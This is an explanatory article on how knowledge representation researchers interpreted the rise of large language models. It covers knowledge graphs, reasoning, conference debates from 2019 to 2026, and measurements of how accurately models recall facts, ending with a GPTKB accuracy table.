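# How the knowledge representation community interpreted the rise of large language models

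## What knowledge representation is and how language models differ from it

Knowledge representation (KR) is the branch of artificial intelligence that writes knowledge down in explicit symbols and derives conclusions from it by stated rules. A KR system stores statements about a domain, such as medicine, in a knowledge base and keeps them separate from the procedures that draw inferences from them, so an editor can add or correct a statement without changing the procedures. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm et al., 2023), a manifesto from a 2022 workshop at Dagstuhl, dates the field's birth to 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes divided intelligence into a representation of the world and a mechanism that solves problems with it.

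Large language models are newer programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Around 2020 they began to answer the kinds of factual questions that KR researchers had spent decades building databases and logics to answer, although nobody had entered the facts by hand. KR researchers disagreed over whether the models replaced their work, depended on it or would merge with it. Much of the disagreement was about reliability, which can mean several different things.

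### The people and their meetings

Knowledge representation researchers belong to overlapping groups. The logicians among them have met since 1989 at the International Conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR). The conference's page, *The International Conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2026), gives the founding thesis that knowledge can often take an explicit, declarative form suited to dedicated reasoning programs.

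The Semantic Web group grew from a 2001 proposal by Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila for a web of data that programs could collect, combine and reason over. It includes the linked-data movement, which publishes datasets on the web with links between them. The group meets at the International Semantic Web Conference (ISWC), where database and machine learning researchers also take part (Ciortea and Tiddi, *ISWC 2026 Call for Workshops*), and at the European Semantic Web Conference (ESWC). ESWC's 2026 *Call for Papers* lists language models among its topics but states that semantic technology "remains a distinct scholarly field".

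Applied ontologists study which kinds of things and relations an information system should recognise. Their main conference is Formal Ontology in Information Systems (FOIS). *Call for Contributions* (Ubbiali, 2025) lists the life sciences, library science and database design among the fields that use their work.

Researchers in automated knowledge base construction (AKBC) try to use software to build large collections of facts, mostly from text. They first met in Grenoble in 2010 and most recently in Budapest in October 2026. The contest described in AKBC's *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction* (2026) gives a fair idea of their standards. Entrants had to get a language model to produce every correct value for a given subject and relation, whether there were none, one or many.

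### Triples, ontologies and reasoners

The smallest unit in much of this work is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Alan Turing, born in, London). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains RDF, a standard for triples. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) explains that RDF names things with global identifiers that look like web addresses, so two databases that share an identifier for London refer to the same city. A set of triples forms a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as the arcs between them.

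A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples about identified entities. Google introduced the term in 2012, and by 2020 it reported that its own graph held 500 billion facts about five billion entities. Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers maintain, supplies structured data to Wikipedia.

Triples alone support little inference. A program can't conclude from (Alan Turing, is a, mathematician) alone that Turing was a person. An ontology makes such inferences possible. It is a formal, shared definition of the classes and relations in a domain, with axioms that a program can reason over. The standard language for ontologies on the web, OWL, is based on description logics, which are fragments of classical logic that researchers restrict so that a program can always finish its reasoning. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology used in more than 80 countries, has over 350,000 concepts. Its editors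 work out which concepts fall under which others using reasoners, which are programs that derive conclusions from facts and axioms by logical rules.

A small example has all the parts. Take three triples:

- (Alan Turing, is a, mathematician)
- (Alan Turing, born in, London)
- (London, located in, England)

Add one axiom, that every mathematician is a person. The reasoner matches the axiom against the first triple and derives a fourth, (Alan Turing, is a, person), which nobody entered. A user can now retrieve Turing with SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of this kind:

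```
SELECT ?who WHERE {
  ?who    rdf:type       ex:Person .
  ?who    ex:bornIn      ?place .
  ?place  ex:locatedIn   ex:England .
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, `rdf:type` is the standard's name for "is a", and `ex:` marks an invented vocabulary. The query means "find every person whose birthplace lies in England". The query engine looks for values of `?who` and `?place` that turn all three lines into triples in the graph, and the only match is Turing with London. Without the reasoner, the first line matches nothing, so the result is empty. Scherp, Groener and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Web*, describe two ways to add the reasoning. The engine can compute every derivable triple beforehand and store it, or it can leave the data unchanged and widen the query, here to "person or mathematician". Both give the same answers but use different amounts of memory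 and time.

Logicians want a reasoner to be sound, deriving only what follows from the premises, and complete, deriving everything that follows. In the example, soundness keeps out anyone who doesn't belong in the results, and completeness ensures that Turing is included. Neither property makes the premises true, so if an editor enters Paris as Turing's birthplace by mistake, a sound and complete reasoner will still draw conclusions from it. Delgrande and colleagues concede that reasoning is often computationally hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every case, so practical systems may limit what the language can express or give up soundness or completeness.

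OWL also makes the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown rather than false. Many database applications instead make a closed-world assumption, under which whatever the system cannot establish counts as false. This graph contains no triple for Turing's doctoral supervisor, so such an application would treat him as having had none, whereas OWL leaves open whether he had one. The open-world assumption suits the web, where no publisher has complete data, but it is awkward for catching gaps in data that ought to be complete. Semantic Web researchers therefore developed separate validation languages, such as SHACL, that treat the data as closed.

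### The same question put to a language model

A language model stores information in billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than in triples and axioms. The parameters determine the behaviour of a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Some earlier models, such as Google's BERT, learned to fill in blanked-out words in mid-sentence instead. The information a model holds in its parameters after training is called its parametric knowledge, and it includes no entry for Turing, for example, that an editor could open and read. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić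 and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a graph, which stores its contents explicitly, with a language model, which keeps only statistical patterns of its training text, spread in latent form over the parameters.

A language model answers a question about Turing's birthplace by prediction. Given the words "Alan Turing was born in", the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, often with some randomness, and the cycle repeats until the answer is finished. If the training text gave the birthplace many times, "London" should be by far the most probable continuation. If the text rarely or never gave it, the same calculation still runs and produces an equally fluent sentence. Razniewski (2022), in *Language models and knowledge bases*, a lecture from the knowledge base construction side, stresses that the probabilities rank tokens against one another and do not measure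 truth. He gives two completions that both scored 84%, Oracle as the buyer of Sun Microsystems, which is right, and Novell as the buyer of Microsoft, which never happened. Models have improved enormously since then, and current assistants go through further training and can fetch documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but they still produce their words by prediction.

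### Why explicit knowledge was expensive

Explicit knowledge has these advantages because somebody has put it into the required form, which is slow work. KR researchers call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The problem emerged with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, which ran on if-then rules. Rudi Studer and colleagues were still discussing it in 1998, and Delgrande and colleagues write in 2023 that formal encodings of knowledge are unavailable for most domains and tend to be expensive to obtain.

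None of the remedies removed the problem. Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, made knowledge easier to enter, but experts still had to work out what to enter. Wikidata's volunteers built a very large knowledge base, but its lightweight schemas support little reasoning. Extracting facts from text by machine takes less work, but it introduces errors and vague terms that an expert then has to check. The hardest case was common sense. Despite projects such as Cyc, which set out to encode everyday knowledge, KR research has produced no successful commonsense reasoner of substantial breadth, according to the manifesto. One reason is the long tail of exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins and birds with broken wings do not. Each exception is rare, but there are so many that one is always likely to turn up.

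Given that record, a program that learned facts from raw text without anyone encoding them was obviously attractive, and Delgrande and colleagues themselves count language models among the promising tools for acquiring knowledge.

The models also bear on an older philosophical claim, the KR hypothesis, which holds that any generally intelligent system must contain explicit symbolic knowledge. In its usual form, given by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Smith, outside observers must naturally take some of the system's internal structures to be statements of what it knows, and those structures must play an essential part in causing its behaviour. A knowledge base meets both conditions, since a person can read (Alan Turing, is a, mathematician) and the reasoner operates on the same string of symbols. Nobody can read a proposition off a list of parameters, so a generally intelligent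 language model would count against the hypothesis unless researchers found structures of the required kind inside it.

Delgrande and colleagues lean towards the hypothesis and hold that declarative representations are essential for any ultimate theory of intelligence. But they call it an open question, and they are unsure whether a system like ChatGPT should count as knowledge-based. The practical case for knowledge graphs does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. A hospital that has to audit its drug terminology needs an explicit terminology either way.

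### Five senses of reliability

Hogan and colleagues open their comparison with a question they put to three language models, probably around the start of 2025, about which winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were born in Latin America. The only correct answer was Manuel Blum, who was born in Venezuela. The first model got a fact wrong, adding a computer scientist who never won the award. The second had its facts right but drew the wrong conclusion from them, adding Silvio Micali, who did win, while giving his country of birth as Italy. The third left out Blum and answered that there were no such winners.

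*Correct recall* means that the facts a system returns are true. Builders of knowledge bases demand very high accuracy. Razniewski recounts that Google did not adopt its Knowledge Vault, a project to extract facts from the web automatically, because fewer than 99% of the extracted statements were correct. Knowledge graphs do worse on breadth. Even the largest, with billions of facts, contain a tiny fraction of what people have written down.

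*Traceable sources* means that users can find out where an answer came from. A graph can carry provenance, a record of each fact's origin, and can show the steps from stored facts to a derived one, although many graphs record provenance patchily. A model on its own provides neither. *Correctability* means that a known error can be fixed and stays fixed. Anyone with write access to a graph can change a wrong triple, and later queries will reflect the change. Hogan and colleagues see only indirect ways to correct a model. Developers can edit the training text and retrain, with no guarantee of success, or they can alter the parameters, but Hogan and colleagues find no principled way to ensure that this has the intended effect.

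*Knowing one's limits* means that a system signals when it has no answer or only part of one. Explicit knowledge is weakest here. If a graph has no triple for Angela Merkel's children, a user can't tell whether she has none or whether nobody entered them. Razniewski grants that the problem is hard for structured knowledge bases too, but argues that they do not make up statements to fill the gap. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support.

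An inference is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Sound reasoners make only valid inferences by construction. This also brings a kind of consistency that can be proved in advance. For example, a graph query for countries that are islands must return the same list as one for islands that are countries, whatever the data. Hogan and colleagues point out that with a language model, nobody can tell from the two requests alone whether the answers will agree.

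## What the field's researchers said about language models, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, published *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They rewrote triples as sentences with a gap, had models such as BERT fill the gap, and counted how often the top guess matched the triple. The main argument for trying this was that it could save labour. A knowledge graph needs a schema, which lists the relations it can hold, and people or extraction programs to fill it. A language model needs neither, and a user can ask it about any relation that fits into a sentence.

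Other researchers soon tested whether bigger models held more facts, and whether they could add facts to a model without side effects. Some builders of knowledge bases grew uneasy. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) granted that most of this work was openly speculative, but thought it implied that models could replace structured knowledge bases. They argued that a language model cannot serve as a knowledge base but could do a great deal to support one.

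### "As" or "for"

The 2021 paper "Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases" argued that language models were not a suitable substitute for explicit knowledge bases. It supported the argument with prompts to GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, and most of the prompts were about Alan Turing. GPT-3 gave London as his birthplace with 83% confidence, but it gave Warrington as the town where he died, when he died in Wilmslow. The error may come from news reports of a plaque to Turing at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, but nothing in the model confirms this. Even if a curator could confirm the cause, the model has no entry to correct.

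When prompted with "Alan Turing married", GPT-3 answered "Sara Lavington" with 21% probability. Turing never married, and Sara was his mother's name. Wikidata can avoid the ambiguity of a missing triple because its editors can state that a person has no spouse, as they have for Turing. When asked which awards Turing won, GPT-3 put the Turing Award first. Razniewski and colleagues attributed errors like this to language models' general inability to separate facts from correlations.

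They also acknowledged GPT-3's strengths. The major knowledge graphs had no relation for who worked with whom, or for whom a song is about. GPT-3 correctly named three of Turing's colleagues when prompted, because it had learned from whole books and articles without being limited by a schema. GPT-3 and the knowledge graphs also failed differently. GPT-3 listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a citizen of France and, less confidently, Canada, but he holds French and American citizenship. Wikidata listed only his French citizenship, so its entry was incomplete but contained nothing false, and people who build knowledge bases much prefer an omission to an error.

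Razniewski and colleagues proposed using a language model to check facts before they are added to a knowledge graph. If an extraction program suggests that Leonardo da Vinci won the Turing Award, a curator can see whether the model gives the statement any support, and reject it if not. They valued this check because it came from text and was largely independent of the graph. They thought that having the model propose new facts would first require major research. They also mentioned the reverse, in which the model looks up facts in an outside store.

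These complaints all rest on anecdotes from one model that only completed sentences. Some, such as the wrong town, are specific to GPT-3. Others, such as the lack of a record of where "Warrington" came from, apply to any model that stores its information only in parameters. Razniewski and colleagues did not always distinguish the two, and much of the later disagreement is about which weaknesses belong to which group.

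### Before and after ChatGPT

Logicians from the KR conference met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, in July 2022, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their manifesto appeared in August 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the discussion. In it, Delgrande and colleagues admitted that progress in KR had not kept pace with machine learning, but argued that machine learning had limitations, for example in explanation and common sense, that "can only be overcome with advances in KR".

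KR researchers had a clear case on explanation. A knowledge base can show that a patient did not receive an effective drug because she is allergic to that class of drug, and the explanation consists of the statements the reasoner used. Their case on common sense was weaker, given KR's own record. The logicians offered non-monotonic logic, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. For example, it can conclude that a bird flies and withdraw this when it learns that the bird is a penguin. But such a logic needs a huge supply of rules with exceptions, and the logicians themselves expected that machine learning might be the main way to acquire them.

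Denny Vrandečić, who led the creation of Wikidata, spoke at the Knowledge Graph Conference in New York on 11 May 2023. The recording he linked in *The Future of Knowledge Graphs in a World of Large Language Models*, on his website Simia, drew more than 10,000 views. The conference's summary (KGC 2023) describes both knowledge graphs and language models as having "incurable weaknesses", since graphs are brittle and models tend to hallucinate. He predicted that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. In a later keynote to librarians, *How knowledge representation is changing in a world of large language models*, he judged that some of the early promises for models may have been exaggerated, but he still expected a massive impact. He did not think it was obvious how the metadata that libraries and hospitals had paid for would fit in.

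Calling hallucination "incurable" is a strong claim, and it implies that language models will always need knowledge graphs. If better training reduces hallucination year by year, that need will shrink.

In the summer of 2023, *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, by sixteen researchers (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023), gave the fullest list of the disputed points. It compared logicians' long-standing trade-off between expressiveness and decidability with a new one that builders faced, between the precision of knowledge graphs (the share of returned statements that are right) and the recall of language models (the share of right statements that the system returns).

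Pan and colleagues observed that YAGO, a graph derived from Wikipedia, has a reported accuracy above 95%, and that many methods for completing graphs with language models fell far short of that. Models did worse on numerical facts, and when researchers asked several of them for birth and death years from Wikidata, none got a single year right. Performance also dropped sharply on long-tail entities. Critics doubted that models reason at all, and in particular that they can tell that every dog is an animal without also concluding that every animal is a dog. Defenders replied that models' ability to generalise from large amounts of text is very valuable, and that models were ready to use for many tasks while graphs remained costly to build.

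Pan and colleagues found faults in ontologies as well as in language models, noting that people choose what goes into an ontology, so its categories reflect their opinions. They also described an advantage of language models that earlier papers had mostly missed. Building a graph from many sources requires elaborate methods to reconcile conflicts between them. Training a language model does some of this automatically, though nobody fully understands how.

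They forecast that two kinds of use would continue side by side: graphs built with help from models, where people must be able to inspect the knowledge, and models that rely on a graph to supply and check their facts, where fluency and breadth matter more. In his ISWC talk later in 2023, *Knowledge Graphs in the Age of Large Language Models*, Gerhard Weikum criticized graphs as much as models. He described the long tail, long lists and counts as gaps in knowledge graphs, then examined how far language models could fill them.

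### Comparing graphs and models with search engines

Most of these papers compared language models with knowledge graphs, although ordinary users also had search engines. Hogan jokingly compared all three in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs & Search Engines*, a 2024 talk at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In Hogan's account, search engines assume that both humans and machines are stupid, and so are widely used and widely useful. Knowledge graphs assume that machines are stupid and humans smart, and are "barely used and barely useful". Language models assume that machines are smart and humans stupid, and are widely used and barely useful.

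The line about graphs is harsh from someone who has spent a career on them, and people have quoted it as a confession. In context it is milder, because language models do no better on usefulness and plain search engines do best. The serious point is that a person has to write a query in a formal language to get the full power of a graph, and hardly anybody will.

Hogan and colleagues worked the joke up into a paper in 2025, with Vrandečić, Weikum and Xin Luna Dong of Meta. They compared the three technologies on fifteen dimensions and then, more usefully, on fourteen kinds of question that people ask. A selection from their ratings:

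| What the user wants | Example | Search engine | Knowledge graph | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact | Who directed the film *Spotlight*? | Broad but noisy | Correct, with many gaps | Broad but noisy |
| An obscure fact | Which galaxy is closest to the Sunflower Galaxy? | Probably there, hard to find | Correct where it has data | Limited storage, hallucinations |
| A current fact | What is Alphabet's stock price? | Fresh | Lags behind | Out of date between training runs |
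| Several facts joined | Which Turing Award winners were born in Latin America? | No reasoning | Formal reasoning | Implicit reasoning, hallucinations |
| A calculation | How many members of the US Congress are under 50? | None | Exact counts and averages | No counting operation |
| An explanation | How do snakes move? | Good | Poor | Good |
| Advice | How can I improve my work/life balance? | Many views, ranked | Poor | Interactive, combines views |

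Knowledge graphs do better than language models on obscure facts and on questions that require joining facts or calculating from them, but worse on nearly everything else. In 2025, four leading graph researchers rated graphs of limited use for common-sense questions and said that language models and search engines excel at them. This is awkward for the Dagstuhl manifesto, in which Delgrande and colleagues had named common sense as a reason why AI would need knowledge representation.

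Their strongest criticism of the models was that their answers were incomplete. They asked an assistant with web search for the European Fellows of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. It gave five correct names and added none when they insisted on a complete list. The ACM's website listed 201. A knowledge graph can at least return every match it contains. They also noted that most graph queries run on a single processor core, whereas a language model needs multiple graphics chips even to name the capital of Venezuela.

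Hogan and colleagues make clear that the ratings describe a language model on its own, with no search engine or other tools attached. Few people use one that way now. Hogan and colleagues accept that retrieval gives a model fresher information, better sourcing and better answers about obscure things, and an assistant that can write and run a short program can count members of Congress. The last two columns therefore compare components, and a table for users choosing between finished products would look different. Hogan and colleagues would not object much to this, because they recommend combining all three.

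### At the conferences

At ISWC 2024 in Baltimore, the *Debate on KGs and LLMs* set Team KG against Team LLM over whether models would "subsume KG capabilities". The debaters were Paul Groth, Irene Celino, Oscar Corcho and Anna Lisa Gentile, all of whom had long careers in structured data. According to KMi's *Recent News from ISWC 2024* (2024), written by attendees from the Open University, the conference settled on the view that models would help the Semantic Web and that its technologies were "absolutely needed to make LLMs succeed". An audience of Semantic Web researchers was always likely to reach that conclusion, which Ora Lassila, one of the three who proposed the Semantic Web in 2001, also expressed in his keynote.

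At ESWC the following June, Raphaël Troncy, of the French engineering school EURECOM, gave a keynote on twenty years of building knowledge graphs and proposed to discuss whether to continue building them, change them or abandon them. Troncy (2025), in *Building Knowledge Graphs For 20 Years*, opened with a small test, trying to find out who the earlier ESWC keynote speakers had been. His own community's data did badly because one conference ontology had too few roles to describe the speakers, and another had disappeared from the web, as had the data that went with a third. He concluded that people undervalue the upkeep of ontologies and graphs, and that factual accuracy remained a persistent problem for language models.

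Troncy spent the rest of the talk on his experience with graphs for tourism, electricity use, classical music and historic silk. In the tourism and energy work, most of the ontologies were flat lists of types with little logic, and the graphs were hidden behind search pages and recommendation systems. Troncy also reported that "LLMs are starving for KGs". In one month his group's music graph alone received 3.4 million requests, including some from crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. AI companies do collect the data, then, but not necessarily because it is in triples, since the same crawlers also collect a great deal of ordinary text. The crawling also slightly weakens the argument of Razniewski and colleagues, because if models train on the contents of graphs, their second opinion on a new fact is less independent than it was in 2021.

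In November 2025, ISWC held a panel in Nara on the relevance of symbolic representation in the age of language models. One panellist was Juan Sequeda, who works on knowledge graphs for companies. In *Trip Report*, Sequeda (2025) expected language models to make knowledge much easier to produce, so that the hard part would become governing many competing versions of the truth. He was willing to give up some formal rigour to achieve this. He also suggested judging an ontology by whether a language model works better with it, which is a large change for a field that judged ontologies by their logic and their fit to a domain.

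Sequeda also recorded a warning from Heiko Paulheim that applies to every experiment on these questions. Models have been trained on practically everything on the web, including the published test sets, so a good score may reflect memorized answers. Paulheim wanted researchers to discard the existing test data, write new data and use it only once. Roberto Navigli argued in a keynote at one of the workshops that models are not enough by themselves, because they still do poorly in languages with little text and because explicit definitions give a checker something to validate the models against.

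None of the three invited talks listed in KR's *Invited Speakers* for 2026 was about language models. Carsten Lutz spoke on which logics match the power of graph neural networks, and João Marques-Silva on flaws in a popular method for explaining machine learning. Magdalena Ortiz spoke on graph data, but closed by saying that the community had a lot of work ahead if reliable reasoning was to prevail in modern AI. At ESWC in Dubrovnik that May, the organisers of the LLMs4KGOE workshop called language models a "paradigm shift" for building ontologies, and warned that AI systems that rely on a flawed ontology will inherit its flaws. Dagstuhl scheduled a seminar for October titled *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs*.

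In 2026, Lassila and James Hendler, two of the Semantic Web's founders, joined Hogan to defend the 2001 proposal in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*. The paper returns to the proposal's opening story, in which software agents arrange physical therapy for the mother of Pete and Lucy. The 2001 plan was to make web pages so explicit that simple agents could do this without great intelligence. The three now concede that building such agents purely from symbols was more optimistic than people had thought. They find it equally optimistic to build them purely from neural networks and then trust them with decisions about a parent's health care. They prefer a neuro-symbolic approach, which combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, and they call it "scruffy", after the old nickname for AI researchers who preferred what worked to what was elegant. They also remark, a little ruefully,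 that semantics and ontologies are fashionable again, but that the excitement now comes from the AI community.

### Where people stood

Very few in the community have argued in print that language models make knowledge graphs obsolete. More often they have raised the idea as a question, as Kai Sun, Dong and colleagues did in a 2024 paper with the alternative title *Will LLMs Replace Knowledge Graphs?* Outsiders have been more direct. Di Maio (2025), writing to a W3C mailing list, recalled Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, speaking of a nail in the coffin for symbolic knowledge representation. Another list member, Patrick Logan, replied that industry was desperate for neuro-symbolic systems, though he did not expect them soon.

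The argument that language models will replace structured knowledge has few defenders, but it is stronger than that suggests. Hogan and colleagues ask why anyone should put effort into structuring what is on the internet if machines can understand all of it. People made that effort because programs could not read. Once programs can read, much of the reason for it goes away, and so does the need for the fixed schema that kept Turing's colleagues out of the graph. Hogan and colleagues reply with examples of what models get wrong, which are good evidence about the models they tried but can't show what later ones will do. A more durable reply is that reading does not produce a record, and a hospital that audits its drug terminology needs a record of which version was in force and who approved it.

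Complementarity is the majority view, and nearly everyone named so far holds some form of it. Its best argument is that graphs mostly leave things out while models mostly make things up, so each can be used to catch the other's mistakes. Its weakness is that it fits both a future in which graphs are central and one in which they are a minor tool that a model occasionally uses. BILAI (2025), an Austrian research programme that joins symbolic and neural AI, conceded in slides for an industry day that graphs cannot stay correct at scale either, and proposed repairing them with neural networks and model-driven agents. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), by more than fifty researchers who met at the AAAI conference, still proposed building something new, an open infrastructure of knowledge modules that draws on forty years of KR.

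Some sceptics object to language models in principle, not only because of their error rates. Jobst Landgrebe and the ontologist Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings, and that no computer can run an adequate mathematical model of such a system. They concluded that machines would never master human conversation. ChatGPT, released a few months later, immediately made that conclusion harder to defend. The obvious objection is that they assume a machine must copy the system to match what it does. Their argument also concerns general intelligence, so it doesn't estimate how often a language model will get facts such as birthplaces wrong.

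Douglas Lenat, who founded Cyc, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more practical case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explaining its reasoning and drawing long chains of deductions, and found language models lacking in several. An inference engine that works from curated knowledge can show every step of its reasoning and the source of every premise. They also criticized knowledge graphs, because triples are too simple to express much of what people say in ordinary English, and preferred Cyc's richer logic. Yet their practical recommendation was close to the majority's: a hybrid in which a system like Cyc checks the model's statements and the model suggests new knowledge for Cyc.

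In *Trust, Semantics, and Large Language Models*, at UQAM in Montreal on 8 June 2026, a speaker proposed using models as "semantic interfaces" to curated data rather than as sources of answers. The user asks a question in plain language, the model turns it into a formal query, and the database returns the answer with its provenance. This would remove the fault that Hogan joked about, since nobody would have to learn SPARQL. In *Do Semantic Web technologies still matter?*, Tomasi made a related case for museums and archives, where she thought language models had made traceable, explicit records more important. However, a model can write a valid query that doesn't match the user's question. A user who can't read SPARQL will not notice, and the provenance will make the wrong answer look well supported.

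### The claims that evidence can settle

Much of the above is a matter of outlook, but a good part of it consists of statements that an experiment could support or refute, which the table lists. Some are claims that a limit follows from what a language model is ("in principle"), and a better model can refute these. Others are reports of how models were doing at the time ("so far"), which a better model only puts out of date. The rest are proposals, and the test is whether they work.

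| Subject | Claim | Kind | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Models do much worse on long-tail entities than on popular ones | So far | Pan and colleagues (2023) |
| | Models get rare values wrong, such as addresses and many numbers | In principle | Razniewski and colleagues (2021) |
| | Models cannot return long lists in full | In principle | Razniewski and colleagues (2021); Hogan and colleagues (2025) |
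| | Methods that use models to complete graphs miss the accuracy graphs require | So far | Pan and colleagues (2023) |
| Citing, correcting, admitting ignorance | A model cannot trace its output to a source | In principle | Razniewski and colleagues (2021) |
| | Nobody can reliably correct a fact inside a model | So far | Razniewski and colleagues (2021); Hogan and colleagues (2025) |
| | A model produces an answer even where none exists | In principle | Razniewski and colleagues (2021) |
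| Reasoning | Models follow statistical patterns and do not truly reason | In principle | Critics reported by Pan and colleagues (2023) |
| | Models struggle with questions that join several facts | So far | Hogan and colleagues (2025) |
| Checking by logic | An inference engine with curated knowledge can catch a model's errors | Proposal | Lenat and Marcus (2023) |
| Answering from a graph | Facts from a graph reduce hallucination, above all on long-tail and joined questions | Proposal | Hogan and colleagues (2025) |
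| | A model can serve as the interface to curated data | Proposal | UQAM (2026) |
| Building ontologies and graphs | A model can vet new facts before they enter a graph | Proposal | Razniewski and colleagues (2021) |
| | Models will allow graphs of unprecedented scale and quality | Proposal | Pan and colleagues (2023) |
| | Systems built on poor generated ontologies inherit their flaws | In principle | LLMs4KGOE (2026) |

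## How accurately models recall facts

Together, the claims about recall form an argument that the knowledge stored in a model's parameters is too inaccurate to replace a knowledge graph. They are the easiest claims to test, because a graph supplies both the questions and the answers. Researchers have tested them since 2019, at first with a method called probing.

### Probing

Petroni and colleagues tested how well BERT recalls facts by using a template for each relation to turn trusted triples into prompts. For example, (Alan Turing, born in, London) becomes "Alan Turing was born in". If the model ranks "London" as the most likely completion, it has recalled the triple. Its score is the share of triples it recalls out of thousands.

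A model that fails on one wording of a template may succeed on another, so a probe gives only a lower limit on the facts the model has stored. Comparing strings can also mark a correct answer wrong, since "UK" doesn't match "United Kingdom". Many newer tests instead ask an ordinary question, let the model answer freely, and have a second model grade the answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

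Taking the questions from a knowledge graph also limits the test to what the graph's builders included. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, held a good deal of information about art periods and people's hobbies, which existing graphs leave out.

### The list of Turing Award winners

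In 2021, Razniewski and colleagues showed how far precision and recall can differ by prompting GPT-3 with "the Turing Award was won by". Of the three continuations they reported, two named winners, John Hopcroft and Andrew Yao, and the third named Stuart Shieber, who had not won. The award had 73 winners at the time, and Wikidata listed all of them.

- Precision = 2 right answers ÷ 3 answers given ≈ 67%
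- Recall = 2 right answers ÷ 73 winners ≈ 3%

A researcher can raise recall by reading further down the model's ranking, but this also brings in more wrong names. If the top 150 continuations included 60 of the 73 winners, recall would be 82%, but precision would fall to 40%. The ranking doesn't show where the winners stop. The same problem arises when there is no correct answer. GPT-3 completed "the first woman on the moon was" with the astronauts Sally Ride and Eileen Collins, although no woman has landed there.

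### Why researchers expected rare facts to fail

If thousands of documents give Turing's birthplace, training pushes the parameters in the same direction thousands of times. A fact that appears in one document gets one small push, which later text can easily undo. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that how often an entity appears in the training text causally affects how well the model memorises facts about it. Since most entities appear rarely, this implies poor recall for most of them.

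Recall also depends on the kind of value. There are only a couple of hundred nationalities, and a model that has never seen a particular person's nationality can often guess it from the name. An address usually belongs to a single subject, so the model has no pattern to guess from. Razniewski and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the address of the Turing Institute in London and got "Dilly's Den", when the institute is at the British Library, 96 Euston Road. They expected models to have the same trouble with many numbers, because knowing other people's birth years helps very little in predicting Alan Turing's.

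Longer lists are harder to recall in full. A model with an independent 90% chance of recalling each of the 73 winners would produce the complete list about once in 2,200 attempts.

### Tests from 2019 to 2024

Petroni and colleagues started the discussion in 2019 with encouraging results from BERT. Blerta Veseli and colleagues suspected that such tests relied too much on well-known subjects. In 2023 they tested models on a random sample of Wikidata and concluded that earlier work had overestimated them. The same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of questions about both popular and obscure entities, and accuracy dropped sharply on the obscure ones. Kai Sun, Dong and colleagues sorted the questions in Head-to-Tail into popular, middling and rare facts and found that accuracy declined from each group to the next.

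The worst result was on birth and death years from Wikidata, where no model got a single one right. Pan and colleagues concluded that using models to fill in numbers was far from practical. They added that PaLM, a very large Google model, had some proficiency with numbers, and that the problem lay with the smaller models most people were using. The result is therefore weaker evidence about language models in general than it sounds.

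### How accurate a graph has to be

The accuracy standards for knowledge graphs, over 95% at YAGO and 99% at Google, still allow many errors. In a graph of 100 million triples, 95% accuracy leaves five million wrong triples, and 99% leaves one million.

Both figures measure precision, with no minimum for recall, so missing facts don't lower YAGO's score. A fair comparison therefore has to let the model choose which facts to give, as a graph's builders choose which facts to include.

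### Overall accuracy

GPTKB is a knowledge graph that a program extracts entirely from one model's memory. The program begins with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945, and asks the model for all the facts it has about him, as triples. The model then picks out the objects that are named things, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the program asks for facts about each of them, and so on. The program reaches Alan Turing after two steps and Kyoto after three.

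Simon Razniewski, lead author of the sceptical 2021 paper, co-wrote the papers on all three large versions. For each version, an automatic judge compared 1,000 random triples with web pages.

| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
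| Fees for using the models | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible, not confirmed | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |

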